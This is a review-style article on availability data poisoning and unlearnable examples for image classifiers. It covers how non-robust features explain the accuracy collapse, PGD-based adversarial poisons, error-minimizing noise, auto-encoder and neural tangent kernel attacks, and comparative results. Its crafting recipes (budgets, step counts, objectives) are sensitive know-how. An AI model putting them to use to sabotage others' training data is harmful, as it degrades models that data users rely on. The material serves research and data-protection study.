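# Non-robust features in data poisoning and unlearnable examples

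## Small training-data perturbations and non-robust features

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data to change how a model behaves. An availability poison is a kind of data poisoning that aims to lower overall accuracy. Someone makes small changes to the training inputs and leaves the labels correct, and a model trained on the result does badly on clean test data. With image classifiers, the changes can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model can lose almost all of its accuracy. One explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on natural data but that a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse.

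A typical experiment uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the ordinary training set, and it reached 94.56% accuracy on the test images. They then changed each pixel value in the training images by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, without changing the labels, and trained the same kind of network from scratch. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 6.25%. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy by only about four points, to 90.52%, so the size of the changes cannot explain the drop.

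The 6.25% score is also odd because it is below 10%, which is about what a network that had learned nothing should score by guessing among ten classes. A score reliably below chance means that the network has learned something that leads it away from the right answer.

### The poisoner and the victim

The poisoner perturbs the data and the victim trains a new model on it. Fowl and colleagues assume that the poisoner does not know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training routine. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls the attack "delusive" and describes it as a game. The attacker takes a clean sample of data and moves some or all of the inputs by no more than a fixed distance, leaving the labels unchanged. The defender trains a model on the perturbed data and is scored on the model's errors on clean data.

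The fixed distance is the poison budget, written ε. Most work on images measures it by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so every pixel may change by the full amount at once. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from dark to bright. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier research in treating noise within this budget as imperceptible. Papers write nearly the same budget as "8", "8/255" or "0.032", depending on the scale they use. Experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, often allow 0.3, almost a third of the range, so their results are weak evidence about invisible changes.

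In symbols, the poisoner wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

Here F is the network, θ its weights, δᵢ the perturbation of the i-th training image, and L the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The right-hand part is the victim's problem of finding weights that make the loss on the perturbed training set small. The left-hand part is the poisoner's problem of choosing perturbations so that those weights have a high loss on new, clean examples from the natural distribution D.

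For simple models such as support vector machines, the inner problem has an exact solution, which early poisoning research used. Deep networks have no such solution. Their weights come from a long run of small updates, so to learn how one pixel of one training image affects the final test loss, the poisoner would have to differentiate through the whole run. The poisoner would have to repeat this computation for each step of improvement in the perturbations. An earlier method shortened the inner run to a few updates, but Fowl and colleagues note that its own inventors found it ineffective against deep networks. Practical poisons therefore replace the two-level objective with an easier one. A common replacement comes from research on test-time attacks.

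### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies it. The weights stay fixed and only the input moves. The usual method of finding one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. It starts at or near the original image x and repeats the update

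$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking its sign discards the magnitude, so every pixel moves by the same step α. The projection Π then limits each pixel's total change from its original value to ε. To make the model assign an image to a chosen class, the attacker instead moves against the gradient of the loss on that class.

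PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, so an input with much higher loss could exist elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would seldom find much higher losses.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Standard training minimises the average loss on the data as given, whereas adversarial training minimises the worst loss in a small region around each input:

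$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2, with the total perturbation limited to 8. The ε in this formula is the defence budget. The trainer usually chooses it without knowing the poisoner's budget, so the two may differ.

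Evaluating an adversarially trained network requires both natural accuracy, which is accuracy on clean test inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs that an attacker has perturbed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% natural accuracy, compared with 95.2% for standard training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its perturbation budget, and a stronger attack may always lower it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the method's main drawbacks as the loss of clean accuracy and the computation needed to generate attacks throughout training.

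A poison made with PGD also consists of adversarial examples, and it may seem strange that training on them should be harmful in one case and protective in the other. Fowl and colleagues point to the timing. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the network changes, which forces the network to classify correctly everywhere within the budget around each image. A poisoner computes them once, beforehand, and the victim only has to fit one fixed, perturbed copy of each image. (Adversarial training on poisoned data in fact recovers much of the lost accuracy in many cases.)

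### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) suggests why a change that people cannot see can carry enough information to train on. It proposes that natural images contain many patterns that predict the class, but that people do not perceive and small perturbations can flip. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor features people recognize, such as ears and tails, over these patterns.

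Their definitions cover two classes with labels y = ±1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker perturbs every input as harmfully as the budget allows:

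$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average correlation with the label, but that correlation turns negative under attack. The feature also helps classify new images, so it is not an artifact of a small sample. Whether it counts as non-robust depends on the perturbation budget ε, because a larger ε lets the attacker reverse more patterns.

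Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features alone can train a classifier. They picked a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A photograph that any person would still call a cat might now be labeled "dog". They trained a new network in the standard way on only these images and tested it on the original test set.

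With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. In a harder version, a fixed rule assigned each original class a target, so that all cats were labeled "dog", for instance. Visible shape then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would have misclassified the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

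In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability to small perturbations depends on the training data as well as the training method.

### What the relabelling experiment implies for poisoning

Suppose the poisoner perturbs a cat image towards the class "dog" but keeps the label "cat". The image still looks like a cat but now contains some of the non-robust features of dogs. A network that learns these features will associate them with the label "cat". Clean photographs of dogs contain the same features, so the network will tend to classify them as cats. This would explain accuracy below chance. Fowl and colleagues made their poison essentially this way, using PGD against a network trained on clean data.

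The fixed-rule experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is equivalent to an adversarial poisoning experiment with the class names permuted. Renaming the outputs of the network that scored 43.7% reverses the permutation; if the rule relabeled cats as dogs, the output "dog" becomes "cat". The result is the same as training the network on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels. The renamed network misclassifies every test image that it used to classify correctly, so its accuracy can be at most 56.3%.

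Tao and colleagues analyse a model of the mechanism in which each input has one strong coordinate, with mean +1 or −1 depending on the class, and d weak coordinates, with means of +η or −η. All of them have noise with standard deviation 1. Suppose η is 0.01 and d is 10,000. A single weak coordinate is almost uninformative, but the 10,000 together are as informative as the strong one, and the best classifier, which uses all the coordinates, is about 92% accurate. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.02 barely affects the strong one but is enough to flip the sign of each weak mean. If the poisoner does this and keeps the labels, the best classifier for the poisoned data gives the weak coordinates negative weight. It is still about 92% accurate on data poisoned in the same way, but on clean data the strong and weak evidence cancel, and accuracy falls to 50%. With more weak coordinates, it falls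 below 50%.

Poisoners also benefit because different networks tend to find the same features. Ilyas and colleagues used a single network to make the fixed-rule data, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the data were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. If networks trained on similar data rely on similar non-robust features, a poisoner can compute perturbations on their own crafting model and expect them to work on a victim model they have never seen.

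There are reasons to be cautious about how much the experiment proves. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing that generalises. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that, in the random-target version, a small part of the accuracy comes from robust features that leak into the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that a feature's usefulness under one way of training is a weak standard, and proposes measuring whether it stays useful across different learning paradigms. This objection matters more for understanding what non-robust features are than for poisoning, where the victim usually uses ordinary supervised training.

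The relabelling experiment shows that networks can learn from non-robust features of natural images, but not that every successful poison works through them. Huang and colleagues perturb images to lower the loss on the correct label, the reverse of an adversarial attack, and a network trained on these images can also perform close to chance. The noise might strengthen features that natural images of the class already have, or it might equally be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label only because the poisoner put it there.

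### From worm signatures to deep networks

The idea that correctly labelled data can mislead a learner is older than deep learning. In 2006 Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Other researchers had already shown that an attacker could confuse Polygraph by getting harmless traffic labelled as worms. *Paragraph* showed that an attacker could mislead it even when all the labels were correct. Newsome and colleagues called an adversary who supplies only correctly labelled samples "delusive", and Tao and colleagues took the word from them.

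One of Polygraph's methods, the conjunction learner, built a signature from the byte strings that occurred in every worm sample it had seen, and flagged new traffic only if it contained all of them. The attack adds useless strings to the worm, which enter the signature because all the early samples contain them. The attacker then leaves one string out of new copies, and these don't match the signature until the learner has seen one and revised it. Then the attacker drops the next string. With 400 such strings, the signature doesn't work until the learner has collected 400 samples. In a simulation with a million vulnerable machines, the worm infected 330,000 before the learner had an accurate signature, compared with 4,990 without the attack.

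The useless strings are shortcuts in the same sense as for images, because they predict the label perfectly in training and fail afterwards. But the worm's author also writes the later samples and can leave the strings out. An availability poisoner doesn't control the test images, and relies on them lacking the planted pattern or containing features that the victim model has learned to associate with the wrong class.

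*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) was, according to Tao and colleagues, the first work to show that the attack was feasible on deep networks. It works on the two-level objective directly. A noise-generator network takes an image and outputs a perturbation within the budget. The procedure trains a stand-in classifier on the perturbed data and records its updates. It then goes back through the record, computes at each point how a change in the generator would affect the classifier's loss on clean data one update later, and adjusts the generator to raise that loss. Looking one update ahead replaces differentiating through a full training run. This cycle runs 500 times, each time with a newly initialised classifier.

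On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.032, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, with the much larger budget of 0.3, it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. Feng and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-10 classifier the noise alone, and it predicted the correct label for 72.98% of the test set. They concluded that the network overfits to the noise, and suggested that the linear behaviour of deep networks was responsible. They published in the same month as Ilyas and colleagues and did not mention non-robust features. Their noise-only result is at least as consistent with the network learning a shortcut as with it learning non-robust features.

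### Other kinds of poisoning, and two uses for this one

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by their effect on the trained model. An availability attack degrades it on nearly all inputs. A targeted attack changes its predictions on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, but leaves it working normally on other inputs. Any of the three can be "clean-label", meaning the attacker controls the training inputs but not their labels.

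Older poisoning research mostly studied how much harm an attacker could do by altering a few samples. Feng and colleagues instead allowed small changes to every sample. This requires extensive access to the data, which saboteurs or the data's owners might have. Tao and colleagues are mainly concerned with sabotage, since a company that scrapes images from sources it does not control could take in a poisoned collection. Owners have the fullest access, and they may want to publish their data without letting others train on it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a working model. Fowl and colleagues add social media companies, which could perturb users' photographs before displaying them, partly for privacy and partly to keep a commercial advantage.

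Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" for this protective use. Their typical case is a selfie that still looks fine as a profile picture but is useless for training. They point out that backdoors cannot serve this purpose because a backdoored model performs well on clean data. Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, does not help a data owner who has no control over the trainer. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish unlearnable data from availability poisoning mainly by intent. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) treat the two as the same and call the data owner the defender and the unauthorised trainer the adversary. "Victim" can therefore mean a company under attack or someone using photographs without permission.

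Saboteurs and data owners may use the same technique, but they need different things from it. NIST observes that availability attacks are usually easy to detect because the model's accuracy collapses. This is a serious weakness for a saboteur, whose victim can discard the model and look for other data. An owner may not mind if the trainer notices, provided that the data remain useless. But in the problem as Huang and colleagues define it, the owner adds the noise once, before release, and cannot change it afterwards. The trainer can keep a copy and try any training method on it, including methods invented after the owner chose the noise.

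## How the perturbations are computed and how far they lower accuracy

The two best-known ways of computing a poison both run PGD on a crafting model. Adversarial poisoning perturbs the images to raise the model's loss on the correct label, while error-minimizing noise lowers that loss. Two other methods, one using an auto-encoder and the other using neural tangent kernels, stay closer to the poisoner's original two-level problem.

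### Raising the loss of a trained model

For adversarial poisoning, which some papers call error-maximizing noise, Fowl and colleagues first train a ResNet-18 on the clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set. They then freeze its weights, θ*, and solve

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i).$$

The weights no longer depend on the perturbations, so there is no training run to differentiate through, and the sum splits into a separate problem for each image. They take 250 PGD steps on each image and save the result with its original label. During these steps they apply random transformations like those that victims use in training, but these seem to make little difference. In a comparison with a different optimiser, the victim's accuracy was 6.17% with the transformations and 6.96% without them.

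Training the model and computing the perturbations took about six hours on four graphics cards. Each image's perturbation is computed separately, so a social media company could perturb photographs as they arrived. The company would need a model already trained on clean data, which Fowl and colleagues list as a limitation.

Victim accuracy fell as the number of PGD steps increased. It was 76.35% with a one-step attack, 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Accuracy also depends on the model used to craft the poisons, which need not match the victim. Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 reduced VGG19's accuracy to 10.98%, while poisons crafted on VGG19 itself reduced it only to 20.88%.

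Poison crafted with an adversarially trained model hardly worked, and the ResNet-18 victim still reached 81.79% accuracy. The non-robust-feature explanation predicts this result. An adversarially trained model relies mostly on features that a small perturbation cannot reverse, so PGD finds little to exploit within the perturbation budget.

### Aiming each class at another class

The objective above does not specify which wrong class an image should move towards. In the class-targeted version, Fowl and colleagues choose a permutation g that sends every class to a different one, and lower the loss on that target:

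$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i)).$$

g adds three to the class number, so all images of class 0, for example, move towards class 3. Their labels still do not change.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the untargeted and class-targeted poisons are about equally strong, lowering accuracy to 6.25% and 7.25% respectively. At 4/255 the class-targeted poison is clearly stronger, lowering accuracy to 23.79%, compared with 40.14% for the untargeted one. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet reached 66.56% accuracy. At 4/255, untargeted poisons reduced this to 45.07% and class-targeted poisons to 3.57%. Doubling the budget lowered these figures to 36.63% and 1.45%.

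Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images into too few classes. PGD moves each image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and with 1,000 classes, images with many different labels may acquire the features of the same few. A feature that appears under many labels does not help distinguish them, so the network does not learn to use it. The class-targeted version gives every class its own planted features, which reliably predict the training label.

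They did not test this by varying how concentrated the targets were, but one observation supports it. Untargeted poisons vary in strength between crafting runs, which would make sense if PGD's starting point affects which classes the images move towards. The untargeted figures, including the well-known 6.25%, come from one of their better poisons rather than an average over crafting runs.

### Lowering the loss while the model trains

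Huang and colleagues reason that a network learns most from examples on which its loss is high. If an image already has a loss near zero, it produces almost no update, and there is "nothing" to learn from it. They therefore look for noise that lowers the loss, and train the crafting model at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big].$$

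This is the adversarial training objective with the inner maximum changed to a minimum. On CIFAR-10, the crafting model first trains for ten batches on images with the current noise added. The procedure then fixes the model's weights and updates the noise on every training image with 20 PGD steps in the direction that lowers the loss, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. These two stages repeat until the model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed training images.

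Huang and colleagues say that the model must take only a limited number of training steps between updates to the noise. This is probably because the model has learned little about the images themselves after ten batches, so PGD has few natural features to strengthen and mostly amplifies whatever patterns the model happens to respond to. In the next ten batches the model learns to rely on those patterns, and the patterns in the noise come to match the ones the model uses to predict each label.

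The noise can be different for each image or the same for a whole class. To make class-wise noise, the procedure goes through images of the class and updates one shared perturbation with a single PGD step on each. This uses a fifth of the training images and takes about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for per-image noise. Class-wise noise also lowers accuracy somewhat more. A ResNet-18 reached 16.42% accuracy with class-wise noise and 19.93% with per-image noise. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 3.95% and 14.81%, against about 71% on clean data. However, a pattern shared by every image in a class is easier to discover.

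Huang and colleagues also tried raising the loss, a few months before Fowl and colleagues, and concluded that it did not work. With adversarial noise computed separately for each image, their network learned almost as if the data were clean. They used 20 PGD steps where Fowl and colleagues used 250, which probably explains some of the disagreement but not all of it, because Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy to 16.53% with only 50 steps. The variation between untargeted poisons may also have contributed, but neither paper isolates the cause.

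### Methods that model the victim's training

Feng and colleagues train their noise-generating auto-encoder on the recorded updates of a stand-in classifier, because neither network converged when they updated the two alternately. With a small change to the objective, which lowers the clean-data loss on a chosen wrong label, the poisoner can also control which mistakes the classifier makes. This came two years before class-targeted adversarial poisoning. On a two-class ImageNet problem, birds against jellyfish, their untargeted noise cut accuracy from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though with a large perturbation budget of 0.1.

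The main drawback is time. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, report that the auto-encoder takes five to seven days to poison CIFAR-10, against about five hours for their own method. They avoid simulating the training run by using a formula for its outcome. The formula relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes a very wide network's output on another. In the limit of infinite width, this kernel stays constant during training. The network's average prediction on a held-out set V, after training on a set D for time t, is then

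$$\bar f(X_V)=K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\alpha K_{DD}t}\big)\,Y_D.$$

K_DD contains the kernel values between pairs of training images, K_VD the values between held-out and training images, Y_D the training labels, and α the learning rate. The perturbations affect the prediction only by changing the kernel values, so a poisoner can directly compute how each pixel of each training image affects the loss on clean held-out images. Yuan and Wu take ten steps of gradient ascent on that loss and limit the perturbations to the budget after each step.

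Inverting K_DD for the full training set would take too much computation, so the attack splits the images into blocks of up to 4,000 and solves each block separately. A ResNet-18 victim still reached 89.78% accuracy when each image was solved alone, but only 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. Adversarial poisoning also computes each perturbation alone and still works, presumably because the model used to craft the perturbations has already been trained on the whole dataset, so it gives every image features from a common set.

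The choice of t also affects how far accuracy falls. With small values, the poison takes effect early in the victim's training. Yuan and Wu's best poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%, while the auto-encoder's poison lowered it to 41.10% in the same test. With t set to infinity, accuracy was 81.45%. Their victims stop training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving, and a poison aimed at the very end of training has little effect before then.

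### Why opposite changes to the loss can both work

Raising the crafting model's loss on an image moves the image away from its class, as that model sees it, and lowering the loss moves it further into its class. Both methods add patterns that predict the labels in the poisoned set, so lowering the loss need not make the image a better training example. The victim model starts from new weights, has no access to the crafting model, and learns any pattern that predicts those labels. Its accuracy on clean images depends on how those patterns relate to the labels there. Random noise drawn separately for each image bears no relation to the labels, which would explain why it does little harm at the same size.

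*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compares the two directions on a simple data model that, like the earlier one, has one strong coordinate and many weak ones. With the same numbers as before, raising the loss reverses the 10,000 weak coordinates and cuts clean accuracy from 92% to 50%.

Lowering the loss instead shifts each weak coordinate by 0.02 toward the correct class, raising its mean from 0.01 to 0.03. The best classifier for the perturbed data gives the weak coordinates too much weight, but they still point to the correct class on clean data, and its calculated clean accuracy is about 90%. Even a classifier that ignored the strong coordinate would score 84%. In this model, making natural features stronger cannot bring accuracy close to chance.

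To do that, the noise must contain something that clean data lack. Suppose the data also have a million coordinates that carry no information about the class, and the poisoner shifts each by 0.02 towards the label. The best classifier for the poisoned data relies mostly on these coordinates. On clean data they contribute only random variation, so accuracy falls to about 58%. Adding more of them brings accuracy closer to 50% but never below it. These extra coordinates are shortcuts, whereas the reversed weak coordinates in the first case are non-robust features attached to the wrong label.

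Real networks are not linear, but one result in the 2022 paper is consistent with this account. Tao and colleagues lowered the loss against a fixed model already trained on the images, and a victim model given standard training on the perturbed images still reached 75.92% accuracy, compared with 22.72% for Huang and colleagues' noise. The comparison is confounded because Tao and colleagues designed their perturbations to reduce robust accuracy and gave the crafting model some adversarial training. Still, it suggests that lowering the loss is not enough to make data unlearnable, and that it matters whether the crafting model learns from the noise as the noise develops.

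Images with error-minimizing noise contain a pattern that predicts the label and is simple enough for a linear classifier to find. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the pixels of the training images. It correctly classified 48.04% of the clean images, 76.12% of the images with adversarial poisons, and 99.98% of the images with error-minimizing noise. Huang and colleagues say that per-image noise has no explicit correlation with the label and that the images leave nothing to learn. These results show that their explanation is incomplete.

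### Accuracy under standard training

Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial poisoning lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more than several other methods did, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 84.24% with TensorClog, an older method designed to make the training gradients vanish, and 53.67% with a method that makes the gradients from the poisoned data resemble those of a harmful objective. It was 31.10% with the auto-encoder and 19.85% with error-minimizing noise.

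Later comparisons ranked the methods differently. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) tested three of them with the same architecture and budget, and Tao and colleagues did the same with four. Hapuarachchi and Xiong reported the most recent figures, using a larger, pretrained network.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Victim | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Auto-encoder | Neural tangent attack | Adversarial poisoning |
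|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 19.85 | 31.10 | – | 6.25 |
| Fu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.66 | 13.20 | – | 16.27 | 22.51 (targeted) |
| Tao and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18 | 94.23 | 22.72 | 17.22 | 11.15 | 8.60 |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong | Pretrained ResNet-50 | – | 30.76 | 40.21 | 55.32 | 76.56 |

Adversarial poisoning is the strongest method in the first and third rows and the weakest in the other two. Error-minimizing noise is the strongest in the 2026 comparison, which also includes four newer poisons. The closest to it of those four, at 32.21%, was a hand-made pattern that changes a single pixel. The test was unusual, though, because Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained for only 30 epochs, with a low learning rate and no data augmentation. Their network was pretrained, so it started with useful features, and such light training may not have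 replaced them with the poison's. They also took several of the poisoned datasets from earlier work, so the budgets may not all have been 8/255. They caution that their ranking depends heavily on the dataset and architecture.

The two 2022 papers are harder to reconcile. Both used a ResNet-18 and the same budget, and their clean accuracies differ by less than half a point, but error-minimizing noise scored 13.20% in one and 22.72% in the other. The published scores do not show which difference in procedure was responsible. There are several candidates, and experiments within single papers show that each can have a large effect:

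- The crafting details change the poison itself. Going from 250 PGD steps to 50 weakened adversarial poisoning by ten points, and using class-wise noise instead of per-image noise strengthened error-minimizing noise by three and a half.
- The victim's architecture matters. Huang and colleagues' per-image noise left a VGG-11 at 29.00% but a ResNet-50 at 18.89%.
- So does the training routine. When Huang and colleagues trained on blends of pairs of images, a common form of data augmentation called mixup, accuracy on their per-image noise rose from about 20% to 58.51%.
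- The moment of measurement can matter too, because some poisons take effect only after several epochs. Early stopping may be one reason why Yuan and Wu's own result for their attack, 33.29%, is so much higher than the 11.15% and 16.27% that others measured.

A difference of five or ten points in accuracy between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one poison is better than another. A difference within one paper is more informative, but only for the training routine that paper used.

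### What a low score can show about the mechanism

Scores below chance are the most informative. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are divided equally among ten classes, so a network that always gave the same answer would score exactly 10%, and random guessing would rarely score more than one point above or below that. A score of 6.25% is far below that range, so some pattern in clean images must be misleading the network. The poisoner could add that pattern within a budget of 8/255, and it also occurs in natural images of other classes, so it comes close to the definition of a non-robust feature.

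Scores at or slightly above chance could have several causes. The network may have learned a shortcut that clean images lack, or it may have learned non-robust features with the wrong labels and some robust features with the right ones, so that the two roughly cancel out, as they do in the model with the 10,000 weak coordinates. All the CIFAR-10 scores for error-minimizing noise in the table are above 10%, so they fit either explanation. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Huang and colleagues' noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 8.22%, but some digits in SVHN are rarer than others, and a network that always answered with a rare digit could score that low.

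Chance is also much lower when there are more classes. Class-targeted poisons left 6.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is below the 10% expected from guessing, but the 1.45% they left on ImageNet is more than ten times the 0.1% expected there. The ImageNet score alone would not show that the network had learned features with the wrong labels. The pattern of its mistakes is better evidence, because a network that has learned cat features under the label "dog" should classify clean cats as dogs in particular.

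## Experiments on what poisoned networks have learned

A network can do badly on clean images because it failed to train, because it memorised its training images, or because it learned to rely on the perturbations. The perturbations may contain features of the wrong class or patterns that natural images lack. Test accuracy alone rarely distinguishes these cases, so researchers have altered the test images, or retrained networks with different labels, to see how the predictions change.

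### The same photographs with and without the poison

Fowl and colleagues tested their victim models on the CIFAR-10 training images with and without the adversarial perturbations. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed images and 6.16% of the clean originals, close to its 6.25% accuracy on test images. Four other architectures correctly classified at least 99.94% of the perturbed images and between 6.15% and 10.98% of the originals.

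The near-perfect fit rules out a failure to train, which is what TensorClog and error-minimizing noise were meant to cause. The score on the originals also rules out ordinary memorisation, because a network that had memorised the photographs' visible content would still recognise them without a perturbation of at most 8/255. Fowl and colleagues describe clean images as adversarial examples for the poisoned network, since each is very close to an image that the network classifies correctly.

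A shortcut could produce the same gap, however, because the clean originals lack the planted pattern.

### Errors that mirror the attack

Class-targeted poisons allow a more specific test, because the poisoner moves every image of one class towards the same other class. Suppose the poisoner moves images of dogs towards cats but keeps the label "dog". The victim can then fit its training data using either the visible shape of a dog or the faint patterns of a cat, because both appear in the images labelled "dog".

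A clean photograph of a cat then matches the victim's training images labelled "cat" in its shape, but those labelled "dog" in its faint patterns. A victim that relies more on the patterns will classify the photograph as a dog. Fowl and colleagues found errors of this kind across the classes. On clean images, the victim confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had caused the crafting model to confuse, although the two were separate networks.

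Dogs and cats illustrate the mechanism but would make a weak test because they look alike. The actual experiment added three to the class number, which moved cats towards frogs and frogs towards trucks. Visible resemblance can't explain why a network would call clean trucks frogs, and a pattern with no counterpart in natural photographs wouldn't cause those particular errors either. The errors are therefore good evidence that the perturbations contain features also found in clean images of the target class.

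Nakkiran (2019) had predicted such errors two years earlier in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by renaming the labels in Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-rule experiment.

### Giving the poisons the crafting model's labels

If the perturbed images contain features of the wrong class, changing the labels to match those features should make the data useful again. Fowl and colleagues tested this on their untargeted poisons by replacing each label with the crafting model's prediction for the perturbed image, without changing the images. For example, if the crafting model classified a perturbed dog as a cat, the new label was "cat". A ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the crafting model's full set of class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its top class.

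All three runs used the same perturbed images, so neither damage to the images nor a general mismatch between perturbed and natural images can explain the original 6.25%. The relabelling is no use as a defence because a victim would need the crafting model, which has to be trained on clean data.

Robust features can leak into the perturbations, as in the random-target experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this leak by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when trained on the random-target data, but 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-rule data. Goh's features were linear, so a more flexible classifier might find more leakage. Untargeted poisons could have a similar problem, because PGD may tend to move an image towards a class it already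 resembles. Some of the 75.69% may therefore come from visible content.

Another experiment by Fowl and colleagues avoids most of this difficulty. They relabelled class-targeted poisons and then removed every photograph of a cat from the training set. The only images left with the label "cat" were photographs of aeroplanes that the attack had perturbed towards the cat class. A network trained on this set could still classify clean photographs of cats, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations contained features that also occur in photographs of real cats.

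The same network failed on frogs. Only cat images had been perturbed towards the frog class, so removing them left no training images with the label "frog". The network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, the label given to the frog photographs in its training set. It had evidently learned some of the photographs' content as well as the perturbations.

### Whether the labels alone could carry the information

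A different objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary, because the labels transmit what the crafting model has learned. Distillation, a common technique, trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's boundaries between classes this way, even from unusual inputs.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar effect without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

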